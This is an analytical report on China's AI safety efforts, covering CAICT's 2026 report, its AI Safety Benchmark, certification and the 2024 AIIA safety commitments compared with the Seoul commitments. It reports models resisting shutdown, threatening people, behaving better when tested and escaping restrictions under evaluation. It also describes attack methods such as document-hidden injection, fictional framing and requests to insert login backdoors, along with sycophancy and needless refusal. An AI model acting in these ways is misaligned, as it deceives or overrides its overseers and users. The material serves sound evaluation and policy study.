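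| **Technology** | Select, train and test the model | Secure the computers and software; add filters | Control access, label output, watch for failures |

A bank might want a model to answer customers' questions about accounts and loans. Before development, managers decide that it may, for example, explain a fee but must not promise an investment return or transfer money. They also assess the possible effects on customers at this stage, while the design is still easy to change. CAICT describes a classification for finance that combines four levels of autonomy with the risk to customers' money, the institution's money and the market. Allowing the chatbot to make transfers would therefore put it under stricter controls.

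The bank will probably adapt another company's model. CAICT points out that such a business knows little about the original training data and must rely largely on filters and its own reference material. Engineers can still compare several models on typical customer questions and check the data used for further training. They test for invented facts by comparing answers with the bank's published rates and rules. They also check that answers fit what the customer said, so that the model doesn't explain a mortgage to someone who asked about a car loan.

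The next step is deployment, which CAICT prefers financial institutions to do on their own premises. This keeps customer data inside the bank but does not make the system secure. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, left a network port open without a password when people used it to install DeepSeek's models. Through such a port, an outsider could use a bank's model or retrieve information from it. The technicians therefore close unused ports, limit each program's permissions and scan the software before launch.

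They also add guardrails, which are filters around a model. A basic guardrail blocks particular words, while a more advanced one is meant to recognise a harmful request even when its wording is innocent. Postal Savings Bank built its own word filter and combined it with a small model to check both customers' questions and the main model's answers. If the chatbot later becomes an agent, another guardrail would limit its actions, for example by requiring the customer to confirm a payment before it is made.

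Once customers are using the chatbot, the bank labels its answers as AI-generated and gives each user access only to their own records. Staff watch for unusual activity and correct the model when its answers become unreliable. Managers have to complete the regulatory assessment and filing, and they need a way to act when engineers find a problem. CAICT observes that AI safety staff in large companies usually sit in one business department and struggle to coordinate the others. At the bank, they might find a dangerous fault but lack the authority to make another department withdraw the product.

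Much of this, such as scanning for open ports, is sound engineering and management rather than new research, so a company can follow a good deal of CAICT's scheme without changing its research programme. Preventing hallucination, however, still requires new methods. The report also collects practices that companies already had, such as Ant Group's filters for its financial assistant and a Tencent laboratory's tool for finding flaws in AI software. A practice's inclusion in the report is therefore not evidence that CAICT caused it.

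### Training a model to give safer answers

The 2026 report recommends three methods for changing a model's behaviour in training. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers write good answers and train the model to reproduce them. If x is a customer's question and y is a written answer of T words or word fragments, training reduces

−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with the sum running from t = 1 to T.

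Here π is the probability the model gives to the correct next fragment. If the probability is 0.5, that fragment adds 0.69 to the total, but at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. For example, the bank could show the model many polite refusals to guarantee a return. The model would learn to write similar refusals, though it may not recognise an unusual version of the request.

Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same question. One answer, y⁺, is safe and the other, y⁻, is unsafe. Developers keep a frozen copy of the original model, π₀, and train the new model π to reduce

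−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]).

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, while β controls how strongly the method responds to a change from the original model. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, then with β = 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The method doesn't need a separate reward model like the kind SenseTime and CAICT described in 2023.

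Group relative policy optimisation, the third method, has the model write several answers to one question. A reward model gives each a score r, and the training program compares it with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.41. The best answer receives an advantage A of about 1.41, the middle two receive 0 and the worst receives −1.41. Training then makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. Scores of 4, 2, 2 and 0 would produce exactly the same advantages, so the method also rewards the best of four poor answers. The chatbot will learn to bluff if the reward model scores a confident falsehood higher than an honest "I don't know".

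CAICT says these methods teach a model to distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones. None of them shows whether the model has learned that distinction or only which answers its trainers prefer.

### Deception and superhuman AI

The 2026 report covers tests for models that behave well only under evaluation, which SenseTime and CAICT's 2023 report did not. CAICT discusses findings that advanced models sometimes resist being shut down, use threats to avoid it or behave better when they detect a test. It attributes the shutdown and threat experiments to foreign laboratories, Palisade Research and Anthropic. These experiments placed models in artificial situations, so they show that the behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur in ordinary products.

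CAICT then describes several ways to look for hidden behaviour. Testers can confuse a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, which makes it harder for the model to behave differently in each. They can disguise a test of a dangerous ability as a routine task. They can have a monitor read the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer.

Companies could turn each of these into a research project, but CAICT's wording gives them less weight. It tells companies to "carry out" red-teaming and "implement" hallucination tests, but only to "explore" tests of autonomy. It credits the autonomy tests to Anthropic, Apollo Research, OpenAI and other foreign organisations, while its examples of filters and software security include several Chinese companies. CAICT also tells developers to set criteria for acceptable frontier risk and gives OpenAI's four-level system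 as an example, but it proposes no thresholds of its own.

CAICT discusses superhuman AI mainly at the end, in its outlook for the distant future. It writes that AI may exceed human intelligence and even become self-aware, and that nobody knows whether its behaviour would remain compatible with humanity's core interests. CAICT recommends research into "safety by design", covering theory, algorithms and system architecture, but it doesn't break this research into tasks, whereas it does for data cleaning and testing.

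Frontier risk takes up roughly three of the report's 44 pages. Examples from finance, healthcare, transport, energy and telecommunications take up about seven, and most of the remaining advice also concerns existing products. CAICT's short- and medium-term priorities have a similar focus: proving where content came from, making AI decisions explainable, improving company management and creating safety tests for particular industries. CAICT wants watermarks that people cannot see and that survive editing. This is a research problem because current hidden marks can be costly and hard to detect accurately.

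### Why CAICT puts industrial problems first

CAICT gives an economic reason for its focus. It argues that hallucination, bias, polluted data and emotional dependence remain unsolved, are getting worse as AI use spreads, and now seriously hinder China from benefiting from the technology. CAICT also sees a worldwide shift from broad concerns to the risks that stop industries from adopting AI. As evidence, it cites the change from "safety summit" to "action summit" in the name of the February 2025 Paris meeting, and Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute.

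The case for working on present failures is strong, because a hospital cannot wait for a theory of superhuman AI before it deals with false medical advice, and better evaluation may help with both. The claim of a worldwide turn toward this work is weaker. CAICT's survey includes a 2025 statement from scientists in Shanghai calling for red lines on AI behaviour and a New York law on the most advanced models. The report also says that research on superintelligence is moving from theory into early practice, which is hard to reconcile with treating its dangers as a problem for the distant future. CAICT's report on the AI industry, published the same month, described models as learning to improve themselves through interaction with the real world.

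CAICT acknowledges that its analysis covers only current technology and risks that have already appeared, and it calls for a view of safety that changes as they do. Frontier risk could therefore become a higher priority.

CAICT's work later in 2026 has so far put more emphasis on agents. In July 2025, CAICT had already released a report on the safety of agents in phones and business systems, which City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) describes as China's first on the subject. In June 2026, CAICT and 360 released a study of agents in companies. They presented agents chiefly as a way to make businesses more productive, and covered evaluation and management as ways to keep agents stable, efficient and safe.

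An October 2026 report by CAICT and the China Institute of International Studies explains China's approach to AI governance and aims to promote international exchange. CAICT also takes part in discussions of research priorities abroad. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists Liu Bo of CAICT as a contributor.

Organisations under CAC have given loss of control more prominence. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released in September, includes preventing it in one of five governing principles and warns that AI is beginning to accelerate its own improvement. That month Wang Lihong, a deputy director of CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, described five areas of AI risk to journalists. *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (孙, 2026) reports that Wang put extreme loss of control in the second area, citing recent cases in which models under evaluation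 escaped their restrictions and attacked real systems.

Those incidents may explain part of the difference, since CAICT's main report came out eight months earlier. They cannot explain all of it, because TC260 had already listed loss of human control as a risk in 2025. A company that took its research priorities from CAICT's January report would start with hallucination, data quality and secure deployment, while one that followed CAC's officials in September would have more reason to study how to keep an agent under control.

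## How the AI Safety Benchmark tests models

In its reports, CAICT tells companies to test their models, and since 2024 it has also run its own tests. Its AI Safety Benchmark is a large collection of questions, images and instructions designed to provoke harmful behaviour. CAICT organises it through AIIA with more than 30 other organisations. A benchmark could steer research more directly than a report does, because a bad score gives engineers a specific fault to fix and a way to check whether the fix worked.

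### From a topic to an attack

The benchmark has more than a million test items and covers more than 30 types of safety problem, according to CAICT's January 2026 report. CAICT sorts these types into three areas: red lines, data security and social ethics.

CAICT's use of "red lines" seems closer to legal compliance than to the phrase's meaning in debates about extreme risk, where it refers to things an AI system must never do, such as copy itself without permission. Elsewhere in the same report, CAICT calls the first area "content security" and writes that the tests help companies stay within compliance limits.

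An attack test usually starts as a plain request for something the model should not provide, which the tester then disguises. CAICT uses more than 20 attack methods and names three of them: adversarial attacks, inducement and prompt injection. If the plain request is for a private person's home address, an inducement might ask for a short story in which a courier reads the address aloud. An injection might hide the request in a document that the user asks the model to summarise. An adversarial attack might use odd spellings or symbols to get past a filter. The benchmark also covers models that describe or produce pictures, so a tester can put the request inside an image.

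Disguises like these make it easy to build a large test set. Combining 50,000 plain requests with 20 attacks each would give a million items that cover only 50,000 different requests. CAICT does not say how many of its items are variants of one another.

How testers attack a model can matter more than the topic they ask about. *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布* (沈, 2026) reports on a separate test in which the data company Dongbi and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics put 313 high-risk questions about science and technology to 38 Chinese and foreign models. Direct requests succeeded 7.6 per cent of the time. Placing the request in an invented scenario raised this to 51.3 per cent, and adding examples of the desired answer raised it to 53.8 per cent. Emotional appeals worked 30.7 per cent of the time, but only 26.5 per cent when the testers added examples. A benchmark of mostly direct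 requests would therefore make the same models look much safer than one full of invented scenarios.

### Judging the answers

CAICT's report does not specify who or what decides whether a model's answer is unsafe, or give a formula for the score. At one minute per answer, one reviewer would need about eight years of full-time work to judge a million answers from a single model. CAICT therefore probably either uses software for most of the judging or uses only a sample of the items in each round.

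Software that scores replies also makes mistakes. A keyword filter may mark a refusal as unsafe because it repeats forbidden words from the request. A second language model can judge the meaning of a reply, but it may miss the same problems as the model being tested.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so a judge who reads only the final answers would miss any sensitive material in the working. CAICT and Ant Group tested the full-size version of DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 per cent of its reasoning passages touched on sensitive categories. They called this a new type of content security risk, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese. However, a model may have to mention a forbidden subject to work out that it should refuse, so a sensitive passage is not always harmful.

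### A worked score

The simplest score is the share of answers that are unsafe. CAICT has published this score for some of its tests, but not the individual items and answers behind it, so the numbers in this example are invented.

| Area | Items | Unsafe answers | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| Data security | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Social ethics | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| **All items** | **1,000** | **62** | **6.2%** |

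If every item counts equally, the model's safety score is 93.8 per cent. Giving each area equal weight instead makes its unsafe rate (2 + 10 + 20) / 3 = 10.7 per cent, which lowers the score to 89.3 per cent.

The choice between these formulas also affects what a company has reason to work on. If its engineers halve the number of unsafe answers on social ethics, from 20 to 10, the first score rises by 1 point and the second by 3.3 points. A company that wanted to raise its score with the least effort would pay more attention to ethics under the second formula.

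Repeated attacks also complicate the score. Suppose a tester tries 20 attacks on each request, and each attack independently has a 15 per cent chance of working. The model resists 85 per cent of the attacks but fails at least once on 96 per cent of the requests (1 − 0.85²⁰). The second figure matters more if the attacker has time to keep trying.

### What a refusal proves

A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score under either formula, but it would be useless because it would also refuse harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about a safe dose. Testers can detect this problem by adding harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and counting how many the model refuses. *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models* (2024) includes prompts to test both whether a model accepts dangerous requests and whether it refuses harmless ones. The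 Dongbi study recommends replacing a single refusal rate with a set of measures that includes how well a model answers well-meant questions. CAICT's report does not discuss needless refusals, so it is unclear whether they affect a model's score.

Even if the benchmark added harmless questions, a model's refusals would show only that it recognises the listed topics in the forms the testers tried. They would not show how the model would behave when faced with a danger missing from the list, or during a long task with access to a company's computers. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would score very well, because a prompt asking for something plainly forbidden is easy to recognise as a test.

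A test of forbidden topics would miss some faults because the prompts that trigger them contain nothing a model should refuse. Researchers at Peking University found that a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 reason without stopping. Random garbled characters could have the same effect. An attacker could use such prompts to waste a company's computing power.

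CAICT accepts part of this criticism. In its January 2026 report, it concedes that methods for identifying and testing AI risks are seriously inadequate. It also says the industry has not agreed on test methods, data set standards or metrics, so results from different testers are hard to compare. It proposes that companies work together to build better tests, especially for sensitive fields such as finance and medicine. These tests would cover more dangers, but a model could still learn to pass them without becoming safe in other situations.

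Refusal matters less in two of CAICT's newer test areas, hallucination and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). To do well, a model has to give a correct answer or stand by one, which is closer to what users need.

### Results since 2024

CAICT published its first results in April 2024. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that only CAICT's was updated regularly, about once a quarter. The benchmarking group SuperCLUE had not added models to its safety test since January 2024. The page for Flames, a test of value alignment by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, had not changed since December 2023.

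The first round covered a wide range of subjects, including an "inclination for anti-humanity" and a category translated as both "appeal for power" and "appeals for rights". The two translations describe different concerns, since a chatbot that demands legal rights is not necessarily seeking control. Either way, CAICT was asking about a model's attitude to humans as early as 2024, though a chatbot's answers are weak evidence of what it would do.

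Later rounds were narrower. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine multimodal models against attacks such as prompt injection. The round for the first quarter of 2025, published on 8 May, tested only for hallucination. CAICT later found hallucination rates above 10 per cent in a test of 15 models, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Ding at first concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but withdrew that conclusion in 2026 after finding that CAICT had also tested models that write code.

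The most recent results, published on 5 November 2026, concern sycophancy. 新浪网's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) reports that CAICT examined whether models kept to the facts, their own judgement and their principles. In a typical test item, a user might insist that a correct answer is wrong, and the model would fail if it gave way.

The 26 models gave in to the user 9.4 per cent of the time on average, and the worst did so 25.5 per cent of the time. Fourteen models had rates above 10 per cent, including six at 15 per cent or more, and 11 had rates below 5 per cent. Only one model was between 5 and 10 per cent, so the models fall into two groups and the average is typical of neither. The results of the better group show developers of the other models that lower rates are achievable with current methods.

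A low rate is not always a good sign, however. A model that never changed its answers would avoid sycophancy, but it would also fail to correct real mistakes that users pointed out. A good test therefore has to include some correct objections, but the published summary does not mention any.

These rounds cannot show whether Chinese models have become safer, because the subject changes from one round to the next. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 showed a 200 per cent rise in harmful output when testers used inducement. That means the rate tripled, but it could have gone from 1 to 3 per cent or from 20 to 60 per cent, and the second would be far more worrying.

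### Who sees the scores

CAICT generally publishes totals and ranges without linking scores to companies. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, and a developer that knows its own score can still see how it compares with others. But customers cannot use the results to choose a safer product, and outside researchers cannot check whether a low-scoring company later improved. Companies also face little of the public pressure that a ranking might create.

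Developers rarely publish safety results themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those results were available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested many more models privately, in which case CAICT may know a good deal about the safety of Chinese models that has not been made public.

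### Testing models that write code

CAICT describes its test set for coding models in more detail than any other part of the benchmark. The set has more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages, 14 basic programming functions and 13 methods of attack. CAICT builds risky samples from fragments of code in open-source projects, then applies the attacks to produce malicious instructions.

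For example, a code fragment might handle logins for an online shop. The risky version could be a request to add a backdoor that needs no password, and the attack could present it as a routine feature for the maintenance team. The model fails if it writes the backdoor. It does not have to refuse the whole job, since it could offer a secure login for maintenance staff instead.

There are 9 × 14 × 13 = 1,638 possible combinations of language, function and attack. If CAICT spread its items evenly, each combination would have about nine. Together, the items are enough to compare models on a whole language or type of attack, but nine are too few to say much about a single combination, because a model that failed three of them might have a real weakness or just have been unlucky.

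In July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model a "controllable" risk (apparently the best grade), three low risk, nine medium and two high. Since most of the models came from Alibaba, the results reflect that company's products more than the Chinese industry as a whole.

This part of the benchmark also looks most likely to influence engineering. The items resemble work programmers give these models every day, and insecure code can do damage even when nobody intends harm. A company that learned its model was weak in one programming language could collect better examples in that language and test the model again.

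### The 2025 version and its frontier dimension

In 2025 CAICT reorganised the benchmark into version 2.0, which has five dimensions: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. The text of the January 2026 report lists them without defining them, so readers have to infer their meaning partly from their names and partly from CAICT's other work.

"Content" presumably covers what a model writes or draws, and "protection" covers how well it withstands attacks. "Application" seems to fit products built on a model, such as agents and coding assistants. "Scenario" probably refers to particular settings, such as a bank or a hospital. CAICT says the industry has too few tests for such settings.

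The frontier dimension is the hardest to interpret. It may cover frontier risk in the usual sense, which CAICT illustrates elsewhere in the report with OpenAI's list of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, persuasion and autonomy. But "frontier" could also mean new topics, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The rounds on hallucination, code and sycophancy do not show which meaning is intended, as none of them measured whether a model could help to make a weapon or escape human control.

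Frontier tests in the usual sense would need a different method from most of the benchmark. A model that refuses to help may still be able to. This matters especially for models like Qwen and DeepSeek, which anyone can download and retrain to stop refusing. To find out how much danger remains, testers have to measure the model's ability, for example by removing its refusals and then giving it difficult laboratory problems. To test for loss of control, they have to give the model a goal and some tools, then watch what it does when a person tries to stop it.

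CAICT knows about such methods, since it describes disguised tests of dangerous abilities and experiments on resistance to shutdown. Including a frontier dimension suggests that it wants the benchmark to cover more than chatbot answers. But without a published method or result for that dimension, companies have little to work on.

### Certificates and a database of flaws

CAICT also runs a voluntary programme that evaluates companies' products. In early 2026 it invited companies to register for the year's first batch of safety evaluations, with tests in June and July. CAICT would then issue certificates and publicise the results. ChinAI's account of the announcement does not mention a price, and it is unclear whether companies pay.

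The evaluations cover much more than language models. They have five categories: platforms, applications, infrastructure, the internal safety of AI, and the use of AI for security work. The products tested include coding models, software for developing large models, and smartphones with AI features. A certificate may therefore cover only how well a phone protects its user's data, or how well an agent automates security tasks, and not whether the underlying model is safe.

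One of the infrastructure tests measures what ChinAI translates as the "AI coding autonomy rate". This may refer to how much a model can do without human help, but the usual Chinese word for autonomy, *zizhu*, can also mean home-grown, and companies use it for software they developed themselves instead of taking it from abroad. The second meaning would fit a test listed under infrastructure, in which case the test has little to do with autonomous AI.

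Companies decide whether to apply, so certificates are a poor guide to the whole industry. Suppose ten companies check their products privately, four find serious faults, and only the other six apply. All six might pass, even though 40 per cent of the products had serious faults. The prospect of a certificate could still encourage the four with faults to fix them before the next round, which would improve safety even if the programme never recorded a failure.

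A benchmark gives a failure rate over thousands of items, whereas each entry in the vulnerability database describes one flaw that somebody has found. CAICT argues that knowledge of such flaws is scattered among companies, which often have to deal with a problem another company has already solved. It is also setting rules for judging the value of each outside report.

Such a database could record faults like the endless reasoning that the Peking University researchers discovered, and other developers could then try the same prompts on their own models. For research, an entry may be more useful than a score because it shows engineers exactly what went wrong. But the database depends on companies being willing to share embarrassing information, and a detailed entry can help attackers if it becomes public before the developer fixes the flaw.

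### The assessment before a public launch

None of these tests replaces CAC's compulsory security assessment, which also examines different things. SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set out what companies had to check for the official assessment. CSET notes in its translation that the document includes guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history, and a clause on the security of the hardware and software supply chain. The national standard that followed, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology*, goes into more detail about training data. It calls for procedures to keep out personal information and copyrighted works unless developers have explicit permission. CAICT's benchmark mainly tests how a finished model responds, so it would not reveal whether a company had permission to use a book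 in training. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

The official system also has gaps. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at CAC's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that regular professional testing was still lacking for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). CAICT works on all three problems, so it could try to supply such tests. But Wang's remark also suggests that CAC does not think existing benchmarks meet this need.

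### AILuminate

AILuminate, which CAICT cites in its report, is the closest international counterpart to the AI Safety Benchmark. It comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems, and covers 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* presents a trial version in Simplified Chinese. The test assumes a user who has little or moderate knowledge of the subject and wants to hurt others or themselves. MLCommons tests complete systems, including their filters. Like CAICT, it withholds names, and it made the Chinese trial's scores anonymous because its benchmark is still under development.

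MLCommons is more open about how it grades systems. It calculates the percentage of responses that break its standard and converts this into one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". The grades are mostly relative to a reference model, which combines the results of the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

A "Good" grade means that a system is about as safe as the best small open models, not that it is safe. In one set of boundaries for violent crimes, a system earns "Good" if 22.8 to 68.4 per cent of its responses break the standard, so it could give unacceptable answers to half of the prompts in this category and still get the grade. Readers can see this because MLCommons publishes the boundaries, but they cannot check in the same way what separates a medium risk from a high one in CAICT's results for coding models.

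### A rival under the same ministry

In July 2026 a second institute under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began to build its own safety benchmark. It invited companies and experts to help, as CAICT had done through AIIA. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre justified the project by saying that current frameworks do not meet the complex needs of safety governance and that companies need a standard platform for testing compliance. This is an implicit criticism of CAICT's work.

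*大模型安全测评基准共建行动正式启动* (朱, 2026) lists six dimensions for the new benchmark: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Most of these resemble those in the 2021 white paper. There is no frontier dimension, although the centre could include some frontier risks under other names. The centre plans to cover 31 specific risks in five categories. Automated tools will test models on large numbers of altered inputs, a technique called fuzzing, and people will oversee the results.

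CAICT had complained six months earlier that the industry lacked a single authoritative test. A second benchmark from the same ministry could make the problem worse. If the two institutes choose different attacks or weight topics differently, a company might do well on one test and badly on the other, and would then have a reason to publicise only the better result. Competition could also help, for example if one institute published its scoring method and companies began to expect the same of the other.

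The ministry's field may already be moving towards common rules. For its sycophancy test in the third quarter of 2026, CAICT drew on a 2026 AI safety evaluation framework for industry and information technology. If both institutes follow that framework, their scores might become comparable. Companies would then have a clearer target, and the people who write the framework would have more influence over what engineers try to improve.

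## What companies promised in December 2024

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments, six voluntary promises launched by AIIA. The commitments go further than CAICT's tests, which companies can take without promising anything about their future conduct, but there is no penalty for breaking them. In *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, called the commitments the strongest collective position Chinese industry had yet taken on the subject.

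### The signatories

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has an English version of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). This version lists the companies by their legal names, some translated literally. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine.

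The other large technology companies on the list are Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Ant Group. Zhipu also signed, as did four older AI companies: iFlytek, which specialises in speech recognition; SenseTime and Megvii, both known for face recognition; and Fourth Paradigm, which makes business software. The remaining three signatories are the security company 360, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

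Most of the leading Chinese developers are among the 17 companies. One exception is Moonshot, a start-up that Singer mentions alongside DeepSeek for a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1. The 17 also include a face-recognition company and a mobile operator, which deal with very different dangers from a developer of large language models, so any promise they could all make had to be fairly general.

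### Six promises and what they require

The companies promise to appoint a leader for AI safety and security and to have specialist teams assess risks. They also promise to manage risk throughout development and deployment, with clear procedures for identifying and reducing it. An outsider could check most of this by asking for an organisation chart and the written procedures.

The companies' promise to set "realistic safety risk baselines" is harder to check because the commitments do not define the term. One supplier of customer-service chatbots might let its model reveal another customer's data in at most 1 of 10,000 test conversations, while a competitor could allow 1 in 100. Both would have set a baseline, and neither would have to publish it.

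The first promise also commits companies to taking "appropriate" safety measures for open-source releases. That could mean anything from adding a licence clause to removing dangerous material from the training data.

Under the second promise, red-teaming experts, who can be the company's own staff, test each model before the company releases or updates it. For large models, they give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. With a medical model, for instance, they might check whether a misleading description of symptoms leads to a dangerous recommendation. The commitments do not say how big a change counts as an update, so it is unclear whether a company that adjusts its chatbot weekly would have to test it every week.

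Third, companies promised to look for poisoned training data, and to encrypt and restrict access to the data they handle in operation. If a law firm uploads contracts for a chatbot to search, the supplier has to stop other customers from extracting them by questioning the chatbot. The English text also includes a promise to "prevent unauthorized outputs". The Chinese text of the 2025 version, published by CnAISDA, shows that this refers to leaks of business secrets, private information and uploaded files, not to censorship.

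Companies promise to monitor the infrastructure, both hardware and software, that their AI systems run on. They also promise to run regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. These tests should find faults like the unprotected network port in Ollama. Companies will also prepare an emergency plan that assigns responsibility and provides for improvements after an incident.

The fifth promise is to disclose safety measures and tell the public about a model's abilities, suitable uses, limitations and risks. Companies can do this through model documentation or service agreements. They do not have to publish test results, so a few paragraphs in a service agreement might be enough to keep the promise.

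Only the last promise, on frontier safety research, directly concerns what companies study. The first five mostly require management and security work, although detecting poisoned data or testing a model's judgement can also require new methods. None of the six mentions politically forbidden content, the main focus of CAC's compulsory assessment.

### Comparison with the Seoul Commitments

Seven months earlier, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had made similar promises at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025), so three of AIIA's 17 signatories have made both sets of promises. The table compares AIIA's text with the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

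| Subject | AI Safety Commitments | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | AI models in general, with extra tests for large ones | Only models at or beyond the level of the most advanced |
| **Responsibility** | A safety leader and specialist teams | Assigned roles with sufficient resources |
| **Testing** | Red-teaming before a release or update | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats; risk assessment before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training |
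| **Limit on risk** | "Realistic" baselines | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples |
| **If risk exceeds the limit** | No specific step | Continue only if safeguards bring the risk below the threshold; otherwise stop |
| **Data** | Checks for poisoning, encryption, access controls | No specific measure |
| **Infrastructure** | Monitoring, penetration tests, emergency plan | Protection of unreleased models against hackers and insiders |
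| **Open-source models** | "Appropriate" safety measures | No specific measure |
| **Disclosure** | Safety measures, abilities, uses, limitations and risks | Abilities, limitations and uses, plus a published safety framework; more detail for trusted bodies such as the home government |
| **Research** | Risks in new applications such as agents and robots | Risks to society; better ways to measure and reduce severe risks |

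The Seoul signatories also promise to encourage outsiders to report flaws and to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images. AIIA's text has no promise about labelling, but this makes little practical difference because Chinese regulations already require companies to label synthetic content.

Singer argues that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, citing similar and sometimes identical wording. In both, companies promise to report their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to apply AI to society's great problems. The resemblance makes some influence likely, but some of the shared ideas are older than Seoul. American companies had promised red-teaming in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the American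 commitments among those that Seoul built on.

Singer also overstates the similarity by describing red-teaming in both texts as a search for severe threats. That is true of the Seoul text, but AIIA's signatories, who also promise red-teaming, prioritize a model's general abilities and its reliability in fields such as education and finance.

### If a model can help make a biological weapon

Suppose a company's testers discover, shortly before a new model's release, that it helps people with little training get much further toward making a biological weapon than they would with a search engine.

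A company that had kept the Seoul Commitments would already have published its thresholds. If one of them ruled out substantial help to an amateur, the company would have to reduce the risk, perhaps by removing knowledge from the model or adding filters, and then test the model again. It could release the model only if the remaining risk fell below the threshold, and would have to abandon the model if no safeguard achieved this.

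Each company writes its own thresholds, which is the weak point. The Seoul Commitments do not mention biological weapons. At the same summit, however, 27 nations agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks that included help with building biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* (2024). A company could still set its threshold so high that only a complete recipe for a weapon would exceed it, but it would have to explain that choice publicly, and outsiders could then criticise it.

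A company that followed only AIIA's text might never discover the problem, because the text does not list biology as a priority for testing. The White House pledge had named it as an area for red-teaming more than a year earlier. If the Chinese company did find the danger, it would have to apply its procedures for reducing risk and tell the public about the danger. It could then add a filter, mention the danger in the model's documentation and release the model, even if determined users could get around the filter. If the company made the model open-source, users could remove the filter. The company itself would judge whether the filter was still an "appropriate" safety measure.

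Even if the company has set a baseline that forbids any help with weapons, the commitments do not specify what it must do when a model fails to meet that baseline. CAICT advised delaying or cancelling some deployments in its risk report of the same month, but the six promises include no such step. CAC could still block the model under its own powers.

The Seoul Commitments clearly have the stronger text for this case, but their signatories do not necessarily behave more cautiously. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the opening of the Paris summit, which was the deadline for signatories to publish their safety frameworks. In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

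### Why the Chinese text has no thresholds

Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, suggests an economic reason. The Chinese government wanted AI to boost growth. It was also worried about the lasting effects of its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, so it wanted to show that it would not overregulate AI. Red lines might have seemed too restrictive.

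Singer writes only that this "could" explain the difference and cites no drafter, earlier draft or official statement. It is an informed guess about motives, though some evidence fits it. The commitments open by saying that a high level of safety should support high-quality development. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), by Singer, Elmgren and Guest, describes a similar change in the rules on generative AI. The government's first draft in 2023 was fairly restrictive, but the final version gave development and safety equal emphasis.

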